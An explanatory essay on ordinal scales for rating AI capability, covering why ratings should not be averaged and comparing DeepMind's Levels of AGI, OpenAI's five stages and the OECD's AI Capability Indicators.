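# Ordinal Scales for AI Capability and the Meaning of Human-Level Performance

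## What an ordinal scale can and cannot say

People who rate artificial intelligence (AI) systems often use a scale with a few levels, usually with "human level" at or near the top. Each level has a *level descriptor*, a written statement of what a system must do to reach it. This is an *ordinal scale*, meaning that its levels are ordered but the steps between them may differ in size. *Human level* means performance equal to that of a stated *reference group* (such as all adults or the best experts) under stated conditions, so two scales that both end in "human level" can require quite different performance at that level.

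A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks mostly test *capability*, which is what a system can do when set up to do its best. Performance in deployment is what the system does in ordinary use, where it may lack the right files or have a user who asks the wrong question. A *capability profile* is the list of a system's ratings in separate domains, such as language, vision or social interaction, before anyone combines them. The profile is *jagged* if it is high in some domains and low in others, compared with people. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is, roughly, AI at human level across most or all cognitive domains, though definitions vary a good deal. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems are better at making the next round of improvements. People disagree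 about whether AGI would lead to such a loop.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has its own set of five-level scales. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (OECD, 2025) argues that levels are useful to policymakers because benchmark results mean little to people outside the field, and even AI researchers are unsure how those results relate to work in real situations. A minister can understand a level descriptor without knowing any test scores. Human abilities also change slowly, so a scale based on them should stay usable while individual benchmarks go out of date, at least until AI passes the top level.

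These are good reasons. They are reasons for having levels, though, and not for doing arithmetic with them.

### Stevens's four types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. Its members debated for seven years and still disagreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) attributed the deadlock to the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and held that different rules produce different kinds of scale. These kinds differ in how freely one can change the numerals without losing anything the scale records.

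| Type | What one must be able to establish | Changes that lose nothing | Example | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | whether two things are the same | any one-to-one swap of labels | numbers on football shirts | the most common category |
| Ordinal | which of two things is greater | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | median, percentiles |
| Interval | whether two differences are equal | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | temperature in Celsius | mean, standard deviation |
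| Ratio | whether two ratios are equal | multiplying by a positive constant | length | coefficient of variation |

Each type also permits the statistics of the types above it. A scale supports a statement if the statement stays true under every change the third column lists for that type of scale. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), who think the scheme does more harm than good, state the ordinal case exactly in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. If *s* assigns numbers to things, a transformation *f* is permissible when *s(i)* > *s(j)* holds if and only if *f(s(i))* > *f(s(j))*. In an example from Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, relabeling the levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 leaves the scale's information unchanged.

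An AI ladder can support claims such as "this system stands above that one in vision" and "it has reached level 3 or higher in six of nine domains", because they hold under any relabelling that preserves the order of the levels. But if a system goes from level 2 to level 3 one year and from level 3 to level 4 the next, its progress was not necessarily steady, because the second step may have been five times the size of the first, or a fifth of it. Saying that level 4 is twice as capable as level 2 would require a true zero as well as equal steps.

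### What renumbering does to an average

Suppose a panel rates two systems in three domains on a scale from 1 to 5. System A gets 3, 3 and 3. System B gets 5, 2 and 1. A has the higher mean (3 versus 2.67), so a newspaper might report that A is more capable.

Then the panel renumbers its top level from 5 to 10 and leaves the descriptor unchanged. B's ratings are now 10, 2 and 1, with a mean of 4.33, while A's mean is still 3. B now has the higher mean, although each system is at the same level in each domain as before.

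| | Ratings | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, top level called 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B, top level called 5 | 5, 2, 1 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 |
| A, top level called 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B, top level called 10 | 10, 2, 1 | 4.33 | 2 | 1 |

B would still come out ahead if the top level were worth much less than 10. If levels 1, 2 and 3 keep their numbers, any value above 6 is enough, so the two steps above level 3 need only average a little over one and a half times the size of the steps below it. It is plausible that the last steps to human level are harder than the first ones by at least that much, but it is also plausible that they aren't, and the ratings can't settle the question.

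The medians and minimums compare as before, with A ahead on both, so they look like the safe choice for ordinal ratings, but there are two problems. With an even number of domains, the usual median is the average of the two middle ratings, which again assumes equal steps. More seriously, Stevens's point about medians concerns many cases on one scale, whereas a capability profile has one rating on each of several scales. Comparing medians across profiles assumes that level 3 in language and level 3 in vision are in some sense equally high. If each domain could be renumbered separately, B could win on the median too. For example, if the levels of the second domain were numbered 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, A's ratings would become 3, 7 and 3, and B's would become 5, 6 and 1. Only the domain-by-domain comparison would stay the same under any such renumbering, with B ahead in one domain and A in two.

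The percentage of correct answers on a benchmark is a proper quantity as a measure of how many answers were correct, but much less clearly one as a measure of ability. Syiem and Velloso point out that an extra mark represents the same gain in understanding everywhere on a test only if all the questions are equally difficult for everyone. Stevens seems to have taken a similar view. His 1959 classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals.

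Treating the steps of an ordinal scale as equal can change practical conclusions. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) took popular measures of how well search engines rank documents, converted them to versions with equal steps, and reran the usual significance tests on standard test collections. On average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly changed. For programs that generate text, *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows that averaging people's ratings of two systems can even give the higher score to the one they like less. It also cites a 2019 count in which 31 of 38 papers treated such ratings as if the steps were equal, and one of those 31 gave a justification.

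### The dispute over averaging

Researchers often average ordinal ratings, and one might object that this has done science no serious harm. Syiem and Velloso sampled 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and counted 257 tests of ordinal data that compared several groups or factors at once. Just over half of these tests involved averaging. Of the 257, 71 were some form of analysis of variance, which compares means, and another 60 used a ranking method that computes averages from the raw ratings as an intermediate step.

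The classic text for the defence is a two-page parable, Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. Lord, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, had already complained in *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (1952) of a popular "libel" on test scores and the statistics that people compute from them. In the parable, a retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low, and the professor asks a statistician whether this could be chance. The statistician finds that the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. The gap is ten times what sampling error would typically produce, and the probability of a gap that large is below 1 in 100 whatever the shape of the distribution. The professor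 protests that nobody can add football numbers, because they are only labels. The statistician replies that the numbers don't remember where they came from. He is right about the machine, because when the professor draws about a billion fresh samples from it, only two have means that far from the average.

The parable is an apparent counterexample to Stevens's rules, because it takes a mean of *nominal* numbers, which the rules forbid, and reaches a sensible conclusion. Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, answered that the freshmen were quarrelling about high and low numbers, and that a shirt number used purely as a label is neither. If the shirts carried arbitrary symbols, the test would make no sense. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that the statistician's conclusion is about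 the machine, not the players. He measures the machine's bias toward low numbers, and that property has equal steps, because mixing the output of two machines half and half gives a bias exactly midway between theirs. On this reading the parable obeys Stevens's rules. They also report that Lord himself accepted a year later that anyone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property that does not depend on the choice of scale should use methods that rely on order alone.

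This reply seems right, and it also applies to AI ratings. If someone suspects a panel of marking one developer's systems down, averaging the panel's marks is a fair way to check, because the question is about how the panel assigns marks. But the size of the steps between marks matters again if the averages are used to judge whether that developer's systems are in fact less capable.

Beyond the parable, Velleman and Wilkinson argue from experience that forbidden statistics have repeatedly given meaningful and useful results. They also complain that real data don't fit Stevens's four scale types. Percentages, for instance, have fixed limits at both ends, so one cannot even add a constant to them freely. Stevens himself allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for averaging ordinal scores because it is often fruitful, but he added that the resulting means are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.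 The argument therefore depends on the empirical questions of how unequal the steps are and how much error results.

Labovitz (1970), in *The Assignment of Numbers to Rank Order Categories*, tried many ways of numbering the same ordered categories, 18 of them generated at random by computer, and found that the choice made hardly any difference. He measured this by the correlation between one numbering and another. The result is reassuring for someone looking for broad patterns in a large survey, but much less so for someone comparing two AI systems. The labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 have a correlation of 0.89 across the five levels, yet switching between them was enough to reverse the order of A and B.

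*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) provides much better evidence, using some 700,000 survey observations from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health as a whole number, and the study tracked whether they then moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital. In 9 of 12 comparisons, that single number predicted the action better than a set of economic and social variables such as income, education and marital status, though several of the margins were tiny. More important here, the relationship was fairly close to a straight line. A one-point drop in satisfaction went with a roughly similar rise in the chance of leaving wherever on the scale it happened.

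Averaging ratings requires this kind of evidence, which shows that a particular scale has roughly equal steps relative to a particular outcome. Other rating scales have less support. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* compared people's direct ratings of their emotions with an indirect scale that had passed a test for equal steps. The direct ratings also passed for only 44% of participants when they rated pleasure and 23% when they rated disgust. The correlation between the two kinds of scale was still about 0.8 on average, but for individual participants in the disgust task it ranged from 0.18 to 0.96. So a rating scale can be nearly linear for one person and far from linear for another, and there is little reason to assume that a new scale for AI will have roughly equal steps. A panel that rates a few systems a year would have far fewer than 700,000 observations with which to check, and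 it would also have to decide what the ratings should predict.

Two systems' average ratings can sometimes be compared without knowing the size of the steps between levels. If each system's ratings are sorted from highest to lowest and one system is level or ahead at every place, its average cannot be lower under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. For example, a system rated 4, 3, 2 stays ahead of one rated 3, 3, 1 however the shared scale is renumbered in this way. With ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 5, 2, 1, each system is ahead at some place, so which average is higher depends on the size of the steps. Jagged profiles tend to produce comparisons of this second kind.

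### Forecasts about levels

Levels are useful to forecasters mainly because they make a forecast specific enough to test. "By the end of 2030 this panel will place some system at level 4 in social interaction" could turn out false, whereas "AI will be much more capable by 2030" hardly could. The specific forecast would also remain the same claim if the panel numbered its levels differently. The OECD planned to use its own scales this way, by asking groups of experts in 2026 which research programmes might bring breakthroughs and on which of the scales.

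Forecasting when AI will reach a given level doesn't require the levels to be evenly spaced. The forecast is a date, and calendar dates form an interval scale, so it makes sense to average several forecasters' dates for level 4. But if the best system took two years to go from level 2 to level 3, we can't conclude without further evidence that level 5 is four years away. Any vagueness in a level's descriptor also carries over to the dates. If one forecaster says 2029 and another says 2045, they may disagree about the pace of AI, or they may have interpreted "human level" with different humans in mind.

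## Levels set by comparison with percentiles of people

Ratings are hard to compare across domains because level 3 in language and level 3 in vision may not be equally high. One remedy is to define every level by rank among people. If level 2 means "at least as good as half the people who have this skill", it means the same thing for writing as for chess. One can then count the domains in which a system has reached level 2 without knowing how far apart the levels are.

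*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known scale of this kind. The team, all from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, released a first version in November 2023 and presented the paper the following year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Six principles for a definition

"Levels of AGI" starts from nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas. The oldest is Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. One of the newest counts the language models of 2023 as AGI. The paper uses their strengths and faults to derive six conditions that a definition should meet.

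1. It should concern what a system can do and leave open how it does it. A system need not be conscious, or think as people think.
2. It should require both generality (breadth) and performance (depth). A chatbot that will attempt any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong has only the breadth.
3. It should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not require physical ones. The authors accept that a body may turn out to help a system learn about the world, and that physical skills make it more general.
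4. It should concern potential, not deployment. A system able to do a job would count even if the law kept it out of that job.
5. Tests should use tasks that people value in real life (the authors' term is *ecological validity*), even where other tasks are easier to score.
6. It should describe a path to AGI, with several levels, instead of a single endpoint.

Having several levels helps sort out arguments about whether AGI already exists. According to the paper, people who called the models of 2023 AGI were describing level 1 of the scale. The older idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do is roughly level 2. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is closer to level 4. People who hold these three definitions could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about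 whether to call it AGI.

### The grid

The scale is a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people. Its two columns, *narrow* and *general*, are levels of generality, which is the range of tasks on which the system performs that well. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills.

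| Level | Standard | Narrow systems (2023) | General systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculators, compilers | people doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU (an early language program) and other simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson, PaLI (questions about images), Jigsaw's detectors of abusive comments, language models on short essays and simple code | none |
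| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) | none |

These placements date from 2023, and the authors called them approximate even then. In a September 2025 revision, they renamed level 4 "Exceptional" but still listed no system newer than 2023. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence. The authors suggest it might also have skills that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or talking with animals.

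"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for writing English is people who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group changes from unskilled people at level 1 to skilled people at level 2. An AI system that does worse than an unskilled person has no level, since level 0 is for things that aren't AI.

Some placements also seem looser than the stated standards. "Levels of AGI" puts DALL-E 2 at Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but the standard for Expert is the 90th percentile of people who have the skill, which is much harder to meet. It is also unclear which skilled adults Siri is supposed to match.

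### What "most tasks" does

A narrow system's level is its performance on its own task. A general system earns a level by reaching it on *most* cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some of them. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made them Emerging AGI overall. The paper recommended that developers publish this mix of levels along with each model.

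The authors decline to put a number on "most", and their remarks suggest different thresholds. They write that a system can count as having a level if it passes the majority of an agreed benchmark at that level. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, because individual people are uneven too. They add that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that the system is not at a level.

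Suppose a system gets the following results on a ten-task benchmark, each given as a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill.

| Task | Percentile | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 99 | Virtuoso |
| Writing a short program | 99 | Virtuoso |
| Summarising a report | 97 | Expert |
| Solving calculus problems | 95 | Expert |
| Writing a short essay | 93 | Expert |
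| Diagnosing illness from case notes | 91 | Expert |
| Planning a trip on a budget | 74 | Competent |
| Reading charts | 58 | Competent |
| Learning an unfamiliar board game | 35 | Emerging |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 | Emerging |

This system is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, because six of its ten results are at or above the 90th percentile. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means at least eight in ten, and an Emerging AGI, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023, if "most" means at least nine in ten. Whether this system would fulfill a forecast of "Expert AGI by 2030" therefore depends on a threshold that the scale doesn't specify.

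The rule has the merit of using only the order of the levels, so renumbering the top level from 5 to 10 can't change any of these results. The results do depend on which tasks are counted. Suppose the testers count translation as five tasks, one for each of five languages, and programming as another five, and the system scores at the 99th percentile on all ten. The benchmark now has eighteen tasks, and the system is a Virtuoso on ten of them. If "most" means more than half, its rating rises from Expert AGI to Virtuoso AGI even though the system hasn't changed.

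The two weakest results in the example are on *metacognitive* tasks, which concern how a system handles its own knowledge and learning. The paper gives these tasks special importance. Nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it, so a general system must be able to learn new skills, including choosing a sensible way to learn them. It also has to know when to ask for help, which requires some awareness of its limits. A system that accurately predicts its own successes and failures can hand a task back to a person before doing damage. The paper adds the ability to model what people think and want, because a system that misreads its users will have trouble doing what they intend.

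The definition of the "general" column includes these abilities, but the paper leaves open whether a system must always pass the metacognitive tasks to reach a given level. If it must, the system in the example is an Emerging AGI on any reading of "most". Requiring these tasks seems closer to the spirit of the paper, since even a system that scores well at calculus is not very general if it learns new games poorly and rarely recognizes when a task is beyond its ability.

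### Driving automation and the separate scale for autonomy

This approach is modelled on the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the six levels. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the car has a single automated aid, and at level 2 it combines several, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, with the driver ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under certain conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

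Morris and colleagues say this standard made it possible to discuss policy and progress on autonomous vehicles clearly, and they wanted the same for AGI. They adopted its scale from 0 to 5 and intended each level to have its own tests, list of risks and ways for people to work with the system. But they used a different kind of criterion. The driving levels are defined by how much of the work the car does, under which conditions, and whether a human has to stand by, not by how the car compares with human drivers.

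In this respect the driving levels are more like a second scale in the same paper, which covers autonomy.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Where the authors think it likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | the person does everything | – |
| 1, Tool | the person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2, Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI |
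| 3, Collaborator | person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | the AI leads; the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5, Agent | the AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI, superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" rates capability and autonomy on separate scales because greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't force anyone to use it. Even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere, a driving instructor would still want a car that the learner has to drive. Someone might likewise build a Virtuoso AGI and let it answer questions only when asked. The paper lists over-trust and targeted manipulation among the risks of an AI consultant, and misalignment and concentration of power as those of a fully autonomous agent. Combining both scales into one number would hide which of these risks a regulator should worry about.

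### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the paper names no test battery. Without one, a panel can place a general system on the grid only by judgement, and two people who accept all the paper's definitions could still disagree about which level a system has reached. The paper says that choosing the tasks is very complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines, so it describes what a benchmark should measure and leaves others to build it. DeepMind's cognitive framework of 2026 takes up some of this work. Leaving the benchmark to others is fair, but the percentiles are less exact than they look, because for most tasks nobody has measured how well people perform.

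"Levels of AGI" proposes a living benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. This guards against systems that do well only on familiar tests, but a system's rating can also fall without the system changing. If testers added two tasks to the example above and the system scored at the 30th percentile on both, it would be Competent or better on eight of twelve tasks. Under the eight-in-ten reading, it would drop from Competent AGI to Emerging AGI. A forecast of when a system will reach a level therefore needs to specify the edition of the benchmark as well as the date.

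Judging a system's potential is also in some tension with testing it realistically. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best pictures. The paper concludes that good benchmarks should approximate deployed performance, which is odd for a scale that is supposed to ignore deployment. I think the two can be reconciled, since the aim of ignoring deployment was to exclude legal and social barriers to release, and a laboratory can give a system to ordinary users without releasing it. But a tester would still have to decide which users' prompts to count.

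Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address a different weakness, the grid's use of only two columns for generality. A program that plays every board game and one that plays only Go both count as narrow, and many different systems count as general. The two argue that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels, above a null value for systems that can't do any task. At G.1 an agent masters one task, such as a single game. At G.2 it masters a family of closely related tasks, and at G.3 it works across domains that require different abilities, such as language and logic. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. They place AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

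These degrees separate systems that the original grid groups together, although Morris and colleagues had already defined generality as a range of tasks that can be wider or narrower, and their two columns simplify that. But the five degrees have no percentiles, so "mastery" and operating "successfully" could mean matching a beginner or a champion. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same degree, although one may be much better than the other at the tasks they share. The phrase "the majority" of domains in G.4 also has the same problem as "most". The two schemes would work better together, with the five degrees as columns and the percentile levels as rows, though someone would still have to choose the tasks.

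### OpenAI's five stages

Not every company's scale uses percentiles. In July 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) quotes the company document that Bloomberg reproduced, and Bloomberg's report describes some of the levels more fully.

| Stage | OpenAI's wording | Bloomberg's description |
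|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | the kind of AI available in July 2024 |
| 2, Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3, Agents | "systems that can take actions" | can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4, Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | can come up with new innovations |
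| 5, Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | the most advanced level |

The stages rank AI systems by role. Only the second compares a system with an individual person, and it gives no percentile. One advantage of using roles is that an assistant that works alone for several days is easier for most people to picture than the 90th percentile across all cognitive tasks. Another is that the top stage compares AI with a group of people working together, which a scale of individual percentiles can't do.

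But the roles are vague, and their wording affects which systems qualify. A good search engine for chemists might count as a system that aids in invention, but a system that comes up with innovations has to do the inventing itself. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" still has no standard definition, and that people apply it both to systems that merely call on software tools and to systems that pursue a long objective independently. Axios suggested that companies might just be replacing one set of vague terms with another.

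The stages also probably don't form a single order. AlphaFold helps scientists make discoveries but can't hold a conversation, so it seems to fit stage 4 but not stage 1. OpenAI could avoid this by requiring each stage to include the ones below it, but then an AI system that was a brilliant inventor but needed instructions every hour would rank no higher than stage 2. The problem arises because OpenAI puts autonomy and ability on one scale. Morris and colleagues avoided it by rating them on separate scales.

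Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the list does not include AGI, so it was unclear which stage would count as reaching it. This mattered commercially at the time because OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point.

OpenAI continued to use the stages for a while. Later that July it posted on X that it was developing levels to "categorize and track AI progress" and that they were a work in progress, as quoted by the technology website Fanatical Futurist (2024). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the new model o1 had brought the company to the beginning of the second stage and would make the third possible "relatively quickly", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). Soon afterwards,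 at the company's developer conference, he said that o1 had "clearly" reached level two because it could do impressive cognitive tasks and was "a very smart model". He also said that OpenAI had adopted the levels because the word "AGI" had become overloaded, according to a transcript of the video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, which includes a clip of his remarks. By September 2026, discussion of whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI had returned to the charter's definition, which requires autonomy, as in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

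## Levels written and rated by expert panels

A percentile scale needs an agreed set of tasks and a measurement of how well people do each one, and for most human skills neither exists. The OECD built its AI Capability Indicators without either. It asked specialists to describe in words five stages leading up to full human ability in each of nine domains, and then to judge how far AI had progressed. The scales appeared in June 2025 as a beta version, after about five years of work. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024.

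### Abilities instead of job tasks

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* describes a project that aims to find out which human abilities machines will struggle to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education people will need as a result. Labour economists used to study such questions by looking at whole occupations. They now usually split each occupation into tasks, because a new technology may take over a nurse's record-keeping without changing the rest of the job.

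The OECD considers this a major advance in economics but a poor way to describe AI. A modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, far more than a minister can follow. Most tasks also draw on several skills, and AI may be good at some and bad at others. Waiting on tables, for example, takes language, vision, a steady hand and a sense of when to interrupt a conversation. Knowing that robots can't do it yet doesn't tell us which of these four is the obstacle.

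The scales cover nine skills: language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; vision; manipulation (handling objects); robotic intelligence (acting independently in ordinary surroundings); metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The list is broader than the one in "Levels of AGI", which leaves out physical tasks. Two of the nine skills require a robot, and the top of the social interaction scale requires a body, so a chatbot could never reach the top of all nine scales.

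The domains also overlap. Robotic intelligence combines perception, movement, language, social skill and problem solving, so a weakness in one of these can lower a system's ratings in two domains.

### How the experts wrote the levels

The core group had 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts, but fewer people wrote each scale. The OECD names 32 authors for the nine scales. Fourteen of them worked on the social interaction scale, while the manipulation scale and the knowledge, learning and memory scale had one author each. Another 25 researchers reviewed the results.

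Each team began by choosing *dimensions*, the ways an ability can be more or less demanding for a machine. For manipulation, these include the movements involved, the objects, the surroundings and any constraints such as a time limit. The team then described five levels that differ in kind and not just in score. A manipulation robot at level 1 moves cereal boxes from positions it has been taught. At level 2 it picks up toy blocks from a table and puts them in a container, at level 3 it sets a table, at level 4 it unloads a dishwasher, and at level 5 it can help a person get dressed.

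Levels 1 and 5 mean the same thing on every scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving pages in a Google search, and machines are often faster and more accurate than people at these. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Levels 2 to 4 mark the main steps in between, which each team chose for itself.

The OECD's levels measure how much of a human ability a system covers, so a system gets no extra credit for doing one part of it better than any human. The game-playing program AlphaZero is at level 3 on the OECD's creativity scale, although Morris and colleagues place it at their highest level, Superhuman, among narrow systems. The OECD may later extend its scales to cover things that no human can do, but it distinguishes these from doing a human task faster or more accurately.

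Finally, the experts looked for the highest level at which AI performed robustly. They used available test results, competitions and analyses of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement.

### The Language scale

Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the Language scale, which has six dimensions. The table below condenses the OECD's level descriptors, with one row per dimension and a last row for tasks the authors consider typical of each level. A *corpus* is a body of text, and *fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

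| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | matches keywords | produces correct grammar | reliably gets meanings right | interprets context | captures style, tone and humour |
| Forms of communication | text only | two forms | most forms | all forms | mixed input from real surroundings |
| Languages | one | those with the most data | a variety, even with modest data | a very diverse set, including some with little data | any language, learned on the fly from small datasets |
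| World knowledge | none | from one corpus | from several corpora | from the whole web | up to date in real time |
| Reasoning | none | basic problem solving | some problem solving, logic and social reasoning | analysis of complex subjects | critical thinking in real life |
| Learning | only rules that people write | retraining, perhaps with a new design | fine-tuning and post-processing | continuous, with no major redesign between versions | lifelong, with no separate rounds of consolidation |
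| Typical tasks | keyword search | parsing sentences | scoring essays, classifying text | dialogue | describing videos, structured reasoning |

To connect the levels with evidence, the authors sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to organise the field, including translation and question answering, and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. Performance on a type of task often corresponded to one of the levels, but the correspondence can shift because researchers make benchmarks harder as systems improve.

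Apple's assistant Siri scored at the low end of level 2. It had much less knowledge and reasoning ability than ChatGPT and handled fewer languages. The best large language models, such as the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT, scored at roughly level 3. They had a great deal of world knowledge and worked in many languages, but they reasoned poorly and didn't keep learning after training.

A single level for language is easiest to interpret if systems improve on all six dimensions together. When they don't, the level depends on how many of a descriptor's requirements a system has to meet.

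### Most aspects or all aspects

The OECD defines what it means for AI to reach a level in two ways. In its overview of the ratings, it requires a system to have "most aspects" of the capability at that level, consistently and reliably. In its account of the method, it writes that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, robustly and reliably.

The OECD's experts placed the language models of late 2024 at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 because the models could not do well-formed analytical reasoning or learn dynamically, and they tended to *hallucinate*, or present false information as true. The experts then settled on level 3 because the models had most of the other aspects of that level.

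The models were close to the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The OECD credits them with three of the six dimensions at level 3, which are world knowledge, languages and learning through fine-tuning. They fall short on reasoning, and arguably on meaning, since a system that hallucinates doesn't reliably get things right. The sixth dimension is forms of communication. GPT-4o handled text, speech and images, which seems enough for "most forms", although the OECD thought that language models struggled with the physical side of communication. If the models pass on this dimension, they meet four of the six requirements and are at level 3 under the "most" rule. If they fail, they meet only half. Under the "all" rule they are at level 2 either way, so the OECD's headline rating for language would have been 2.

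This count gives every dimension the same weight, which the OECD doesn't claim to do. The rating also depends on the wording of the descriptors. At level 3, the full scale requires "some forms" of logic and social reasoning, while the shortened version in the overview refers to "advanced" logical and social reasoning. GPT-4o fit the full scale's wording much better. One of the three failings that supposedly held the models back, a lack of continuous learning, isn't a failing at level 3, because that level requires only fine-tuning and continuous learning first appears at level 4.

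The two rules may be compatible if they apply to different things. After stating the "all" rule, the OECD adds that a particular system may lack some aspects because of its design, and that the scales reflect the general state of the art. Perhaps AI as a field must have every aspect of a level, while a single system needs only most of them. But then the "all" rule could be easier to satisfy, even though it sounds stricter. Ten systems that each have a different tenth of a capability would together have all of it, although none would come close to having most of it.

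Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach a level on these scales should state whether a system must meet all of the level's criteria or only most of them. If it must meet all of them, a single persistent weakness can hold its rating down for years. If most are enough, a system could reach level 5 in language without understanding jokes, even though level 5 is supposed to cover the whole human ability.

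### Nine ratings from several kinds of system

The OECD rates the best AI of any kind in each domain. The right-hand column of the table gives the OECD's ratings for language models alone, where available.

| Domain | Rating, November 2024 | Systems behind the rating | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | large language models | 3, barely |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | 2 |
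| Problem solving | 2 | symbolic planners and solvers | 1, for the kinds of problem they can handle |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | large language models | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | large language models | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | specialised vision systems | – |
| Manipulation | 2 | robotic arms in factories | – |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | delivery robots, industrial automation | – |

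Creativity shows most clearly what this choice does. On that scale, an output at level 1 is useful, at level 2 it is also new, and at level 3 it is also surprising. AlphaZero found efficient strategies that surprised people, so the domain gets a 3. The experts considered language models too dependent on existing human writing to go far beyond it, and put them at level 2 because what they write is useful and occasionally new. (Elsewhere the OECD is more generous and finds surprise in recent foundation models too.)

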